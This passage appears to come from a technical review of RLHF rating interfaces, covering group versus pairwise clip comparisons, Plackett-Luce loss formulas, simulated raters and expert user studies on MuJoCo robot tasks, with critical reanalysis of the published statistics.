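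The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. Clips in a group resemble one another, so a camera angle that hides a fault in one will probably hide it in the others. If half the error variance is common to all the clips in a group, the chance of a wrong verdict on groups of eight rises from 2% to 17%. People may also struggle to average 16 clips and may rely on the few they remember best. In Kompatscher and colleagues' study with experts, 10.8% of labels were wrong with the group interface and 12.8% with pairs, a much smaller improvement than the calculation gives for uniform groups. Either mixed groups or shared errors could explain this.

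### Training on the verdict itself

These problems arise because the program splits a verdict into pairs. It could instead use a formula for the probability of the whole verdict, so that each verdict adds a single term to the loss.

The usual formula for ranked lists is the Plackett-Luce model, which *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) credits to work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. For three clips with total rewards $R_a$, $R_b$ and $R_c$, the probability of ranking them in that order is

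$$P(a \succ b \succ c) = \frac{e^{R_a}}{e^{R_a}+e^{R_b}+e^{R_c}} \times \frac{e^{R_b}}{e^{R_b}+e^{R_c}}$$

If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the probability is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With only two clips, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

Splitting a full ranking into pairs does little harm under this model. Each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but splitting loses the dependence between pairs from the same ranking, as *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) still finds that the estimates are about as good as those from the full formula. It also finds that splitting a partial ranking can make the estimates inconsistent, meaning some error remains however much data there is.

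A group verdict is a partial ranking, because it puts one group above the other and leaves the order within each group open. Splitting the verdict into pairs can distort the odds a model learns. Suppose the Plackett-Luce model gives clip $a$ twice the weight of each of clips $b$, $c$ and $d$, so the true odds that $a$ beats $c$ are 2 to 1. A rater ranks all four clips but reports only which two came top. When $a$ and $c$ are in different halves, $a$ is in the top half 2.33 times as often as $c$. A model fitted to the derived pairs will learn odds of 2.33 to 1, and collecting more answers will not correct this.

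Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe which pairs are safe to use. Their method looks for separators, which are items whose position relative to every other item is known and which have at least one item below them. It uses only the pairs that match a separator with an item below it, and gives all the pairs from the same separator equal weight. When each group has at least two clips, no clip is a separator, because its position relative to the others in its group is unknown, so the method would use none of the 24 labels in the example. But if a rater prefers a single clip to a whole group, that clip is a separator and all the resulting labels are safe.

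This result may matter less for a short rating session than for a large survey. Khetan and Oh point out that an inconsistent method can have a smaller error when there is little data, because its estimates vary less. They also estimate a separate score for each item, whereas a reward model has to generalise across clips.

The Plackett-Luce model can be applied to ordered groups without splitting them. The direct method adds up the probabilities of all the full rankings that fit the verdict, which for groups of six and four means 6! × 4! = 17,280 rankings. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives a much faster method, in which the computation grows with the cube of the group size instead of its factorial. For a group of eight, the cube is 512 and the factorial is 40,320.

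This would solve the problem of dependence, but it would not help with mixed groups. The formula gives the probability that every clip in the better group ranks above every clip in the other, which is a much stronger claim than the rater makes by preferring one group overall. It also treats the verdict as a choice of the best six clips out of ten, which has 210 possible outcomes, when the rater only chose between two existing groups.

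Jeon, Milli and Dragan's general account of human feedback suggests a better fit. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for one or more trajectories. The instruction "avoid the rug", for example, stands for all the trajectories that stay off the rug, and its value is their average reward. They do not discuss groups of clips, but the same approach would give each group the average reward of its members, $\bar{R}_A$ or $\bar{R}_B$. The probability that the rater prefers group A would then be

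$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar{R}_A}}{e^{\beta \bar{R}_A}+e^{\beta \bar{R}_B}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the rater chooses the option with the higher reward. It could be set higher for larger groups because verdicts on them are more reliable. In the calculation above, a verdict on uniform groups of eight would need a $\beta$ about three times that of a comparison of two clips.

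Suppose group A contains five walking clips, which the reward model scores at 3 each, and a clip of a fall that the rater forgot to remove, which it scores at −3. Group B contains four clips scored at 1 each. The rater prefers A, which also has the higher average score, 2 compared with 1. Under the group formula with $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.31, and training raises the scores of all six clips in A equally. Under the all-pairs rule, the loss is 18.6, and the four labels that rank the fall above a clip in B account for 86% of it. Training then pushes up the fall's score about eight times as hard as each walking clip's, even though the model was right to score the fall low.

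The group formula counts each verdict once and doesn't require every clip in A to beat every clip in B. However, one verdict would reveal very little about individual clips, so the model would need many verdicts on overlapping groups to learn which clips were good. And if a group never lost a comparison, training could keep widening the gap between its score and those of the other groups without limit. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) prevents this in ordinary rankings by adding artificial comparisons with an imaginary item, which keeps every score finite.

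It is also uncertain whether people judge a group by its average. Kompatscher and colleagues asked which group came closer to the desired behaviour, and a rater could reasonably choose the group with the best single clip. The group formula would then misrepresent the answer too, and neither research group reports testing such a formula.

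## Tests with simulated raters

Researchers usually test a rating interface with programs before they test it with people, and sometimes they test it only with programs. One reason is that programs answer almost instantly. Reinforcement learning gives different results each time it runs, so researchers repeat every experiment from several random starting points, called seeds. Comparing two interfaces on six tasks with five seeds takes 60 training runs. If each run needs 400 answers at four seconds each, a person would spend about 27 hours answering.

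Another reason, which Lee and colleagues give in *B-Pref*, is that nobody can directly access a person's underlying reward, so it is hard to measure whether an agent has learned it. With a simulated rater, researchers can score the trained agent on the same true reward that produced the rater's answers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses simulated feedback to make its experiments reproducible and to include larger environments.

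### Building a simulated rater

The studies that Lee and colleagues built on had used a perfect rater, which always picks the clip with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* replaced it with a program that can also skip questions, declare ties and make several kinds of error. For each pair of clips, the program works as follows:

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a set minimum, it skips the pair.
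2. If the two totals are closer than a set threshold, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks a clip at random, with the better clip more likely to win.
4. With a small probability $\epsilon$, it then reverses its answer, like a person who presses the wrong key.

The probability in the third step comes from the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

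Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps, and $\beta$ controls how consistently the rater picks the better clip. When $\beta$ is 0, the rater picks at random. When the two clips' total rewards differ by 1, the rater picks the worse clip 27% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and about 5% of the time if $\beta$ is 3.

The number $\gamma$ makes the rater short-sighted by giving less weight to the earlier steps of a clip. Suppose one clip has rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and another has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The first clip has the higher total, 1.7 against 1.6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weighted totals are 1.46 and 1.49, so the rater will tend to prefer the second clip because its last reward is higher. The effect grows with clip length. In a 50-step clip, the first step would count for about 0.6% as much as the last.

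Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 algorithm on two walking tasks and two robot arm tasks, with ten runs each, changing one setting at a time. Both algorithms did fairly well when the rater's answers were correct, but often did poorly when the rater reversed 10% of its answers or chose at random with $\beta = 1$. Training on slightly softened labels, a standard remedy, did not help.

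On Quadruped, a difficult task with a four-legged robot, raters who skipped pairs or declared ties taught the agent better than the perfect rater, who always chose one clip. This is probably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips gives the reward model as strong a label for a trivial difference as for a large one. If so, the tie and "can't tell" buttons in the 2017 interface improve the labels as well as making the rater's job easier.

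These raters became a standard tool. *RIME* (2024) presents an algorithm for learning from unreliable labels and reuses the perfect, tying and mistaken raters. Its tying rater has a threshold that rises with the agent's average return, so as the agent improves, larger differences count as ties. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) also simulates raters who make mistakes or pay uneven attention to a clip, but it uses "myopic" for a rater who gives less weight to the end of a clip, the opposite of its meaning in *B-Pref*. The two papers' results for "myopic" raters therefore concern different errors.

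Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each of their simulated raters may not exactly model a real person. An error rate of 10% and a $\gamma$ of 0.9 are useful for finding out which algorithms are fragile, but they are not estimates of how people behave.

### CLRVis against comparisons of single states

Testing an interface requires a more elaborate program to simulate the rater, because it must choose what to compare as well as answer. Zhang and colleagues built one for CLRVis, the map on which raters pick and rank clusters of still images.

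Zhang and colleagues used three tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, but gave each a new goal. Reacher had to get as close as possible to its fixed dot. HalfCheetah had to do a headstand, and its true reward fell as its body moved away from a target angle of 1.25 radians. Swimmer, a body with two joints, had to curl into a horseshoe. Its reward was the product of the two joint angles, which is positive when both joints bend the same way and negative when the body forms a Z. The researchers also removed the usual penalties for joint effort, since a person could not see it in an image.

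The simulated rater first runs a clustering algorithm on the map and discards clusters that are too small or too varied. It then sets evenly spaced target values between the lowest and highest average reward of the clusters, and picks the cluster closest to each target. Finally, it ranks the chosen clusters by their average true reward. The ranking is always correct for the averages, so a label is wrong only when a state in a lower-ranked cluster has a higher true reward than a state in a higher-ranked one.

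The baseline was a version of the 2017 method that compares single states. Zhang and colleagues gave it a perfect rater and counted each answer as three seconds, the lower end of the range in the 2017 study. To estimate how long a CLRVis ranking takes, a person timed several rounds, from when the map appeared until they submitted the ranking. The researchers could then plot both methods against estimated human time.

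With little human time available, CLRVis did much better than the baseline on Reacher and HalfCheetah over five seeds. On Swimmer, both methods soon matched an agent trained on the true reward. Zhang and colleagues then tuned the baseline's settings and gave it much more time on the two harder tasks. On Reacher, the baseline took 3,345 seconds to reach its best result, and CLRVis reached the same level in 1,330 seconds, about 2.5 times as fast. On HalfCheetah, the baseline took 12,489 seconds and CLRVis took 1,800, about 7 times as fast.

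The researchers had expected the baseline to catch up with or overtake CLRVis in the long run, because all its labels were correct. It came close but stayed slightly behind. This suggests that covering many more states is worth getting some labels wrong, at least on tasks this simple.

The size of the speed-up depends on the assumption that each answer takes three seconds. The figure comes from people watching video clips, and a person may judge two still images faster. At three seconds each, the baseline's times correspond to 1,115 answers on Reacher and 4,163 on HalfCheetah. CLRVis would lose its lead on Reacher if a person could answer in about 1.2 seconds, which seems fast but possible for obvious pairs. On HalfCheetah, a person would have to answer in 0.43 seconds, which is too fast for a considered judgement, so that lead is much safer.

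Neither ratio measures an advantage over the original 2017 method, which compared clips and needed significantly fewer comparisons with them than with single frames. Zhang and colleagues used single states so that both methods would receive the same kind of information. This choice isolates the effect of clustering better but weakens the baseline.

The researchers also ran CLRVis with a real person on Reacher and Swimmer, using three seeds. On Reacher, the person and the simulated rater taught the agent about equally well. On Swimmer, one simulated run failed, which made the person appear to do better. Swimmer is also an easy test because it needs just one round of feedback. The researchers left out HalfCheetah because it would have taken too much of a person's time. The evidence for the sevenfold speed-up therefore comes entirely from the simulated rater, and no person used the baseline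 on any task.

### Three simulated raters for group comparison

Kompatscher and colleagues used a larger simulation to separate the effect of comparing groups from the effect of choosing them. They trained agents on six tasks with five seeds each, using three kinds of simulated rater:

- The pairwise rater compares the two clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.
- The groupwise rater compares two groups suggested by the score for between-group and within-group variance, with at most eight clips per group.
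- The interactive rater picks its own groups by looking at their average true returns, and spreads its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviours to the best.

All three raters see the true reward with random noise added. The pairwise rater prefers the clip that seems better. The other two prefer the group with the higher average, but skip the comparison if the rewards in the two groups overlap too much.

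The table shows the average true return of the final agents, with the standard deviation over five runs. Higher is better in every row, including Reacher, where returns are negative.

| Task | Pairwise | Groupwise | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 ± 471 | 1,754 ± 851 | 2,053 ± 443 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 ± 195 | 1,372 ± 799 | 1,269 ± 1,583 |
| Walker | 92 ± 155 | 118 ± 268 | 603 ± 642 |
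| Reacher | −280 ± 110 | −239 ± 78 | −202 ± 49 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 ± 389 | 18,363 ± 263 | 18,259 ± 261 |
| GridWorld | 762 ± 85 | 712 ± 23 | 770 ± 31 |

The interactive rater beat the pairwise rater on all six tasks. If the two were equally good, one or the other would win all six about 3% of the time. The groupwise rater beat the pairwise rater on five tasks, all except GridWorld, although the paper's caption gives the number as four.

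Most of the individual gaps are uncertain. For Hopper, the interactive rater's lead of 832 points is about 2.9 times its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations. On every other task, the lead is less than twice its standard error. For HalfCheetah, the interactive rater's standard deviation is larger than its average, so some runs must have gone much better than others. The easy tasks left little room for improvement, and the gains on MountainCar and GridWorld were about 1%.

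The final return also depends on when training stops, so a ranking at another point in training could differ. On HalfCheetah, the interactive rater's agents reached their highest average return before one million steps, while the groupwise rater's agents needed six million to overtake them. On Walker, the average return fell after two to three million steps.

### What the 69% gain measures

Kompatscher and colleagues state in their abstract that their approach increases final returns by 69.34%. This figure compares the interactive rater with the pairwise rater over all six tasks (p = 0.009). They also report that the groupwise rater did 41.3% better than the pairwise rater and that the interactive rater did 28.04% better than the groupwise rater, but neither difference was statistically significant.

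The three percentages appear to be differences on a common scale, because the interactive rater's 28.04% advantage over the groupwise rater is exactly 69.34 minus 41.3. If they were ratios, that advantage would be about 20%, since 1.6934 divided by 1.413 is about 1.20. The paper describes a scale on which the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the results, runs from 0 to 1. If the percentages use this scale, the average rose by about 0.69 of the interquartile range.

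A gain of this size need not mean 69% more reward. If the quartiles for a task were 1,000 and 2,000 points, a gain of 0.69 would be 690 points, which is a 69% increase for an agent that starts at 1,000 and 35% for one that starts at 2,000. In the table, the interactive rater's average return is 68% higher than the pairwise rater's on Hopper, 119% higher on HalfCheetah and about 1% higher on MountainCar. Percentages make little sense on Reacher because the returns are negative. A common scale is a reasonable way to combine such different tasks, but a reader of the abstract would probably take the figure to mean 69% more reward.

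The reported p-value is consistent with a test that treats the 30 runs for each rater as independent. Runs on the same task share its difficulty and quirks, so 30 runs on six tasks provide less evidence about new tasks than 30 independent results would.

### The number of labels

Part of the gain probably comes from having more labels. On average, the pairwise rater produced 400 labels, the interactive rater 690 and the groupwise rater 1,209. The interactive rater produced fewer than the groupwise rater because it often chose similar groups and then discarded them for overlapping too much. It still reached a slightly higher average return, which suggests that its labels were more useful, although the difference could be due to chance.

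Kompatscher and colleagues repeated the simulation with the same number of labels for every rater. On the normalised scale, the averages were 0.920 for the interactive rater, 0.582 for the pairwise rater and −0.003 for the groupwise rater. The interactive rater's lead over the pairwise rater, about 0.34, was no longer significant (p = 0.078). It was roughly half the original lead, if the two scales are comparable. The experiment does not establish whether interactive choice helps when it brings no extra labels.

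With equal label counts, the groupwise rater did significantly worse than the pairwise rater (p = 0.035). This would be expected if the labels from a group verdict are partly redundant. The paper describes the main experiment as using 400 comparisons, so the groupwise rater's 1,209 labels work out at about three per comparison. At that rate, 400 groupwise labels would come from about 130 verdicts, compared with 400 separate judgements for the pairwise rater.

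Kompatscher and colleagues call the equal-label setting unrealistic, because producing more labels is the main benefit of comparing groups. That is fair, but equal numbers of comparisons are also unrealistic, because a rater has 16 clips to watch when comparing two groups of eight and only two when comparing a pair. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' simulation, theirs does not count this extra time. An interface that triples the labels per comparison would save no time if each comparison also took three times as long.

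### A rater that can see the true reward

The biggest problem with the simulation is that the interactive rater chooses its comparisons by looking up the true average return of each group and picking groups that cover the range evenly. A person has to explore the chart, watch clips and form an impression of which behaviours are good, and may overlook the best clip. In most real applications, there is no numerical true reward to look up.

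The researchers justify this design by arguing that a person exploring the behaviours can see differences in quality that the reward models cannot detect. People certainly have knowledge of the goal that an untrained reward model lacks, but the simulated rater has it for every clip, instantly and without noise. Its results are better understood as an estimate of what a well-spread set of comparisons could achieve than as a forecast of what people would do with the chart.

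The design also makes it hard to say how much grouping contributed. Unlike the pairwise rater, the interactive rater compares groups and chooses them with knowledge of the true reward. A rater that compared single clips but chose them by true reward would have separated these two effects. If it had performed as well as the interactive rater, the benefit would have come from the choice of comparisons, and a simple list of clips might have worked as well as a chart of groups.

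The same objection applies to CLRVis, whose simulated rater also uses the true reward to pick clusters at evenly spaced levels of quality. This is less worrying for Reacher, because the real person in the check did about as well without knowing the true reward. Kompatscher and colleagues' evidence from people comes from their separate study with ten experts, which allowed the same amount of time for both interfaces.

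Some of the accuracy that Kompatscher and colleagues report also comes from how they set up the simulation. They found slightly fewer errors in group comparisons than in pairs because they added separate noise to each clip and averaged it within each group. Skipping groups that overlap removes many of the hardest comparisons too. No simulated rater misses a bad clip among eight playing at once, or makes the same error on every clip filmed from a poor angle.

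A more realistic simulation would give the rater information only about the clips it had "watched", add noise to that information, and count the viewing time. Its choices of what to compare would then be imperfect in the same way as its answers.

### Where the errors fall

Simulated raters predict human ones better when they make similar kinds of errors, as well as a similar number. Most simulations reverse answers at random, whereas people are more likely to confuse clips that look alike or miss a small detail, such as a ball partly hidden behind a goal.

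Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated errors of this kind. They fixed the share of wrong labels at between 10% and 40% and varied which pairs the rater got wrong. In some experiments, the errors fell on clips with similar movements, and in others on pairs for which the reward model predicted nearly equal returns. The learner was RIME, the 2024 algorithm, which tries to detect and correct wrong labels.

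With 30% wrong labels on HalfCheetah, agents reached an average return of 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on pairs with close scores from the reward model. On Walker, the average was higher with errors on close pairs (498) than with random errors (363), although both averages varied widely between runs. At an error rate of 10%, errors on close pairs did more damage than random ones in 83% of cases across three tasks. Algorithms that do not filter labels often did better than RIME, which filters them on the assumption that errors are random.

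Structured errors can also do less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, to judge images of a pole balancing on a cart. It got 45.8% of the labels wrong, barely better than guessing. The agent trained on these labels achieved an average return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, so they had little effect on what the agent learned.

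The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of label quality. Two interfaces with 10% wrong labels could produce very different agents if one led raters to confuse similar clips and the other led them to overlook falls. Li and colleagues leave studies with people to future work, so it is still unclear which of their error patterns resembles that of human raters.

### Simulated and human labels on the same tasks

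*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly compares agents trained with simulated labels and agents trained with human ones, on seven datasets with five runs for each. The method learns from a fixed collection of recordings and uses a few labelled pairs (ten per dataset in the main experiments) to predict the labels of thousands more. The human labels for the three walking and hopping datasets came from an earlier project. The researchers collected those for the four robot arm tasks from four people without a robotics background.

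The average score was 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human labels. On the robot arm tasks, the scores never differed by more than two points, and on Hopper human labels did slightly better than simulated ones. On one collection of Walker recordings, however, the score fell from 108.1 with simulated labels to 90.8 with human labels, a much larger drop than in the average.

The Walker result is worse than it looks, because in a separate test an agent trained on the same recordings with a reward of zero at every step scored 100.7. Half of those recordings show expert behaviour, so an agent can do well by imitating them. The human labels apparently led the agent trained on them away from behaviour it would otherwise have copied. Such datasets can also make a rater look better than it is, because an agent may score well with little help from the labels.

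Human labels were similarly uneven in the 2017 study. Simulated raters seem to predict human results fairly well when people can easily see whether a task succeeded, such as whether a drawer is open. They are less reliable when quality depends on details of movement or when people value something that the true reward leaves out, so no single correction would convert simulated results into human ones.

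These comparisons also concern only labels for pairs that an algorithm had already chosen, so they provide no evidence about whether people explore a map or chart as well as a program with access to the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training can influence which preference model raters follow, so a simulated rater that matches people under one set of instructions may not match them under another.

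## Tests with people: group comparison and user-chosen queries

Unlike the simulated rater, a person using the group interface cannot look up the true reward and has to find useful comparisons by exploring the chart. To test whether people can do this, Kompatscher and colleagues first taught three simulated robots new behaviours themselves, then asked ten experts to use both the group interface and an ordinary pairwise one.

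### Three behaviours with no ready-made reward

The researchers chose behaviours that had no existing reward function. HalfCheetah learned to stand up and sit from 601 labels, which took about 35 minutes of exploring and comparing. Walker, a two-legged robot, learned to do the splits from 616 labels in 40 minutes. Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 labels in 34 minutes.

The demonstrations show that people can use the chart to teach movements that take time to recognise, which CLRVis could not handle because its raters saw only still images. Nobody taught the same behaviours with the pairwise interface, so the demonstrations do not show that the chart works better than pairs of clips. The researchers were also operating their own tool, and the paper describes one success per robot without saying how many attempts it took. There was no true reward to check against, so the only test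 of success was whether the robot in the video seemed to be doing the right thing.

The 2017 backflip, which took 900 comparisons and just under an hour, is a poor baseline because that robot learned a different movement with different software. Each of its labels was also a separate human judgement, whereas the 1,032 labels for Hopper's double backflip came from judgements about groups. The double backflip averaged one label every two seconds, compared with one every 3.5 seconds for HalfCheetah and 3.9 for Walker, so the Hopper groups were probably larger. A fairer test would give the same people equal time with each interface and ask independent judges to compare the resulting videos without knowing which interface produced them.

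### The expert study

The study with experts included a baseline interface. Kompatscher and colleagues recruited ten people who had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year (2.5 years on average). Eight already knew about RLHF. Each expert used both interfaces, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either one.

The task was to teach Hopper to move forward. The experts had the same instructions as the 2017 raters, which were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. After a 10-minute tutorial and 20 minutes of free practice, they gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface, in seven three-minute rounds. After each round, the program retrained the models for about two minutes and then produced new clips.

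The researchers told the experts using the group interface to follow the program's suggestions two-thirds of the time. The experts did so fairly closely, finding about a third of their comparisons by exploring the chart.

All but one of the experts produced more labels with the group interface:

| Expert | Pairwise labels | Group interface labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 192 | 417 | +117% |
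| E2 | 138 | 345 | +150% |
| E3 | 225 | 277 | +23% |
| E4 | 165 | 261 | +58% |
| E5 | 226 | 327 | +45% |
| E6 | 198 | 520 | +163% |
| E7 | 210 | 348 | +66% |
| E8 | 235 | 226 | −4% |
| E9 | 202 | 584 | +189% |
| E10 | 248 | 502 | +102% |
| Average | 204 | 381 | +87% |

The average gain was 86.7%. Kompatscher's thesis, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had reported 71.2%. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since the average increase of 177 labels is about 4.5 times its standard error. But it varied between people, from almost nothing to nearly three times as many labels.

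The error rate was 10.8% with the group interface and 12.8% with pairs. Agents trained with the group interface achieved an average return of 1,043, compared with 648 with pairs. Seven of the ten experts got a better agent from the group interface. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference in returns is statistically significant, because the sample was small.

### More labels, perhaps fewer decisions

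The 86.7% gain is in the number of labels, and each group verdict produces one label for every clip in the larger group. The paper does not report how many verdicts the experts gave. If the larger group contained two clips on average, an expert gave about 190 verdicts in 21 minutes, slightly fewer than the 204 with pairs. If it contained four, the expert gave about 95.

The experts may therefore have made fewer decisions with the group interface even though they produced more labels. This would also explain an odd result for E1, who was the only expert to consider the pairwise interface efficient and the group interface inefficient, yet produced more than twice as many labels with the group interface. Raters notice the decisions they make but have no sense of how many labels the program makes from each one.

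Judging a group can provide more evidence than judging a single pair, so fewer decisions would not make the group interface worse. But the number of labels alone is not enough to determine how much more the reward model learned.

### What counted as an error

Kompatscher and colleagues counted a label as wrong if it disagreed with the true reward, which differed from the rule they had given the experts. In the usual version of the task, Hopper earns reward for moving forward and for every step it stays upright, and loses a little for joint effort. If one robot dives to the right and falls while another stands still, the dive is better under the instructions, but the true reward may be higher for standing still. An expert who followed the instructions perfectly could therefore have given labels that were counted as wrong. The same applies to ties, since height is part of the instructions but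 not of the usual reward.

The two error rates therefore measure disagreement with the true reward. Comparing them is not a fair test of the interfaces, because the questions differed. In the group interface, the experts chose about a third of the comparisons themselves, and a rater who picks an obvious contrast, such as a group of hops against a group of falls, will make few errors but may teach the model little. The researchers could have separated the effect of the interface from the difficulty of the questions by including a fixed set of clips in both sessions.

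The difference between the error rates is also uncertain. The gap of two percentage points would be about 2.2 times its standard error if every label were an independent answer, but about 1.6 times if each group verdict produced four labels that were all right or all wrong. Because the group interface produced more labels, wrong labels rose from about 26 to 41 per expert, while correct ones rose from about 178 to 340.

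Kompatscher and colleagues acknowledge that comparing groups could in theory cause more errors and call for research into when this happens. Their result is good evidence that careful experts can avoid a large increase in errors on a simple task, but weaker evidence that grouping makes people more accurate.

### Better agents for some experts

The difference in returns matters most for judging label quality, because it measures what the agents learned. The average lead of 395 points is large, but each expert trained only one agent per interface. If these runs varied as much as the simulated ones on Hopper, chance differences between runs alone would give the average lead a standard error of about 200, and differences between people would add to this. If neither interface were better, the group interface would still win at least seven of ten times in about 17% of such studies.

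The individual results also suggest that how people used the interface mattered more than how many labels they gave. Three experts got worse agents with the group interface, but only one expert gave fewer labels with it, so at least two got a worse agent despite giving more labels. Kompatscher and colleagues attribute such cases to less valuable feedback and conclude that the interface requires skill and effort.

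The best agent in the study had a return of over 2,500. Its teacher, E7, gave 348 labels with the group interface, fewer than the average of 381. E7 also trained the second-best agent with the pairwise interface, so some of this success probably came from E7's skill.

### The cost in effort

The experts rated the group interface higher for efficiency and usefulness but lower for ease of use. All ten liked the information it provided, and nine felt they had more control. One said it was useful to see earlier preferences and where the clips came from. Seven were negative about the information in the pairwise interface, and one expert, E3, called it "slightly boring and repetitive".

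The extra control required more effort from users. One expert said the group interface "needs several rounds to get used to", which is a large part of a session with only seven rounds. E7 found it "more cognitively demanding" despite getting the best result with it. The study measured mental effort only indirectly, through interviews and ratings of ease of use. It was also too short to show whether the effort would decrease with practice or whether tired raters would start judging large groups carelessly.

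All ten participants were experts in reinforcement learning, so they probably knew what sort of comparison helps train a reward model. The doctors and game designers Kompatscher and colleagues have in mind would know more about the desired behaviour but less about how to teach it.

### Who should choose the comparison

The instructions in the expert study left only about a third of the choices to the experts, so the study did not test the "full control" that Kompatscher attributes to the interface in Aalto University's *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*. The study also cannot separate the effect of choosing comparisons from the effects of grouping clips, seeing the whole range of behaviour, and reviewing earlier answers.

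An earlier experiment on labelling images separated some of these effects. In *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, Bernard, Hutter and colleagues (2018) asked 16 people with backgrounds in data analysis to help train programs to recognise handwritten digits. They saw a map of unlabelled digits, each shown as a cross, with similar digits close together. In the first part, participants only chose which digits to label. When they clicked on a cross, the program revealed the digit and filled in the correct label, so nobody could make a labelling error.

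The researchers compared these choices with those of 16 active learning algorithms and with random selection. On an easy task with two kinds of digit, the programs trained on people's first 20 choices identified 96% of new digits correctly, compared with 85% for the algorithms' choices. With all ten kinds of digit, the figures were 42% and 35%.

People did better early on because the model had too few labels to guide active learning, a problem known as cold start. The algorithms probably missed some kinds of digit altogether, while people could see separate clusters on the map and sample each one. With ten kinds of digit, the algorithms did worse than random selection until they had about 50 labels.

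But people's choices were far from ideal. A program that tested every possible next label and chose the most useful one reached 70% accuracy after 20 labels on the hardest task. Results varied more between people than between algorithms, so letting people choose helped on average but made some results worse.

In the second part, participants assigned the labels themselves, spending five minutes with each of four interfaces. The interfaces differed in whether the participant or an algorithm chose the digits, and in whether digits were labelled one at a time or several at once. When participants could draw around a group of digits on the map, they labelled about 450 on average, and the slowest of them labelled more than the fastest person using any other interface. Yet the programs learned more from the digits chosen by the algorithm, though there were far fewer of them.

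Bernard and colleagues explain that participants spent a lot of time selecting and cleaning up large groups of the same digit, and that many never labelled all ten digits because their instructions had not told them to. This is the clearest example of an interface that produces more labels but not better training data. It also suggests that simply telling raters to cover the whole range of behaviour before adding more examples of the same kind could help.

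The two parts together suggest that people should choose the first examples and an algorithm should choose more of the later ones. Bernard and colleagues propose a similar combination. Kompatscher and colleagues instead told participants to follow suggestions two-thirds of the time throughout the session, including the first round, when the reward models had been trained on the least feedback. But an agent keeps producing behaviour that its reward model was not trained on, such as its first successful hop, so people's choices might remain useful for longer than they did with a fixed set of digits.

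Bernard and colleagues also found that participants preferred maps that displayed the program's current predictions, and that these maps tended to give slightly better results later in the task. These findings don't necessarily count against Kompatscher and colleagues' decision to hide predicted rewards. The program filled in every label correctly in the first part of the digit experiment, so that part could not test whether seeing predictions influences people's answers.

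Algorithms can also be based on people's methods. Bernard and colleagues identified ten strategies participants used, such as starting with dense clusters, spreading choices evenly over the map, and looking for outliers. A follow-up, *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms* (2018), turned such strategies into formal rules. Some of these rules greatly reduced the cold-start problem, and some could outperform existing active learning later in the process.

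Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed *SENIOR*, which chooses pairs of clips with obvious movement in different directions so that people can compare them easily. Agents trained with *SENIOR* needed less human feedback and learned faster than those trained with five other methods, on six simulated robot arm tasks and four real ones. *SENIOR* also changes how the agent explores, so these results do not show how much the choice of clips contributed. Still, they suggest that a rater may not need to choose the comparisons if the algorithm accounts for what a person can judge.

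### Letting people decide when to answer

People can also choose when to give feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) examined this for robots that work alongside people. The review screened 199 records and included 20 publications from 2020 to 2025. Eight of the cited studies measured the quantity of feedback, the most common measure. Only two measured whether the feedback was correct, and one measured its timing.

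The experiment took place in virtual reality. Participants sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a robot brought new crates and took away the finished ones, crossing the paths of two other robots. In a small window, participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance to other actors". One group of 23 people could open the window whenever they liked. For the other 21, it appeared after every third crate that the robot delivered to a conveyor belt.

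People who received prompts gave 9.2 answers on average, compared with 5.2 for those who did not. Mental effort and time per answer did not clearly differ between the groups. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones.

After the session, participants reported in a questionnaire how safe they had felt. Among those who chose when to answer, people who had felt safer gave a larger share of positive answers. Their odds of giving a thumbs-up were about 2.9 times as high for each one-unit increase in perceived safety on the study's normalised scale. Among those who were prompted, the odds were about 1.07 times as high, so their answers were almost unrelated to how safe they had felt. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on the statistical model's logarithmic scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so a real difference is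 likely but its size is very uncertain.

The evidence on physical danger is much weaker. The detailed estimates do not clearly support Coroiu and colleagues' suggestion that self-initiated feedback was more sensitive to safety violations. Greater danger to the participant made a thumbs-up slightly less likely in the prompted group, as one would expect, and had almost no effect in the self-initiated group. The estimates for danger to the other robots point the opposite way, but are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

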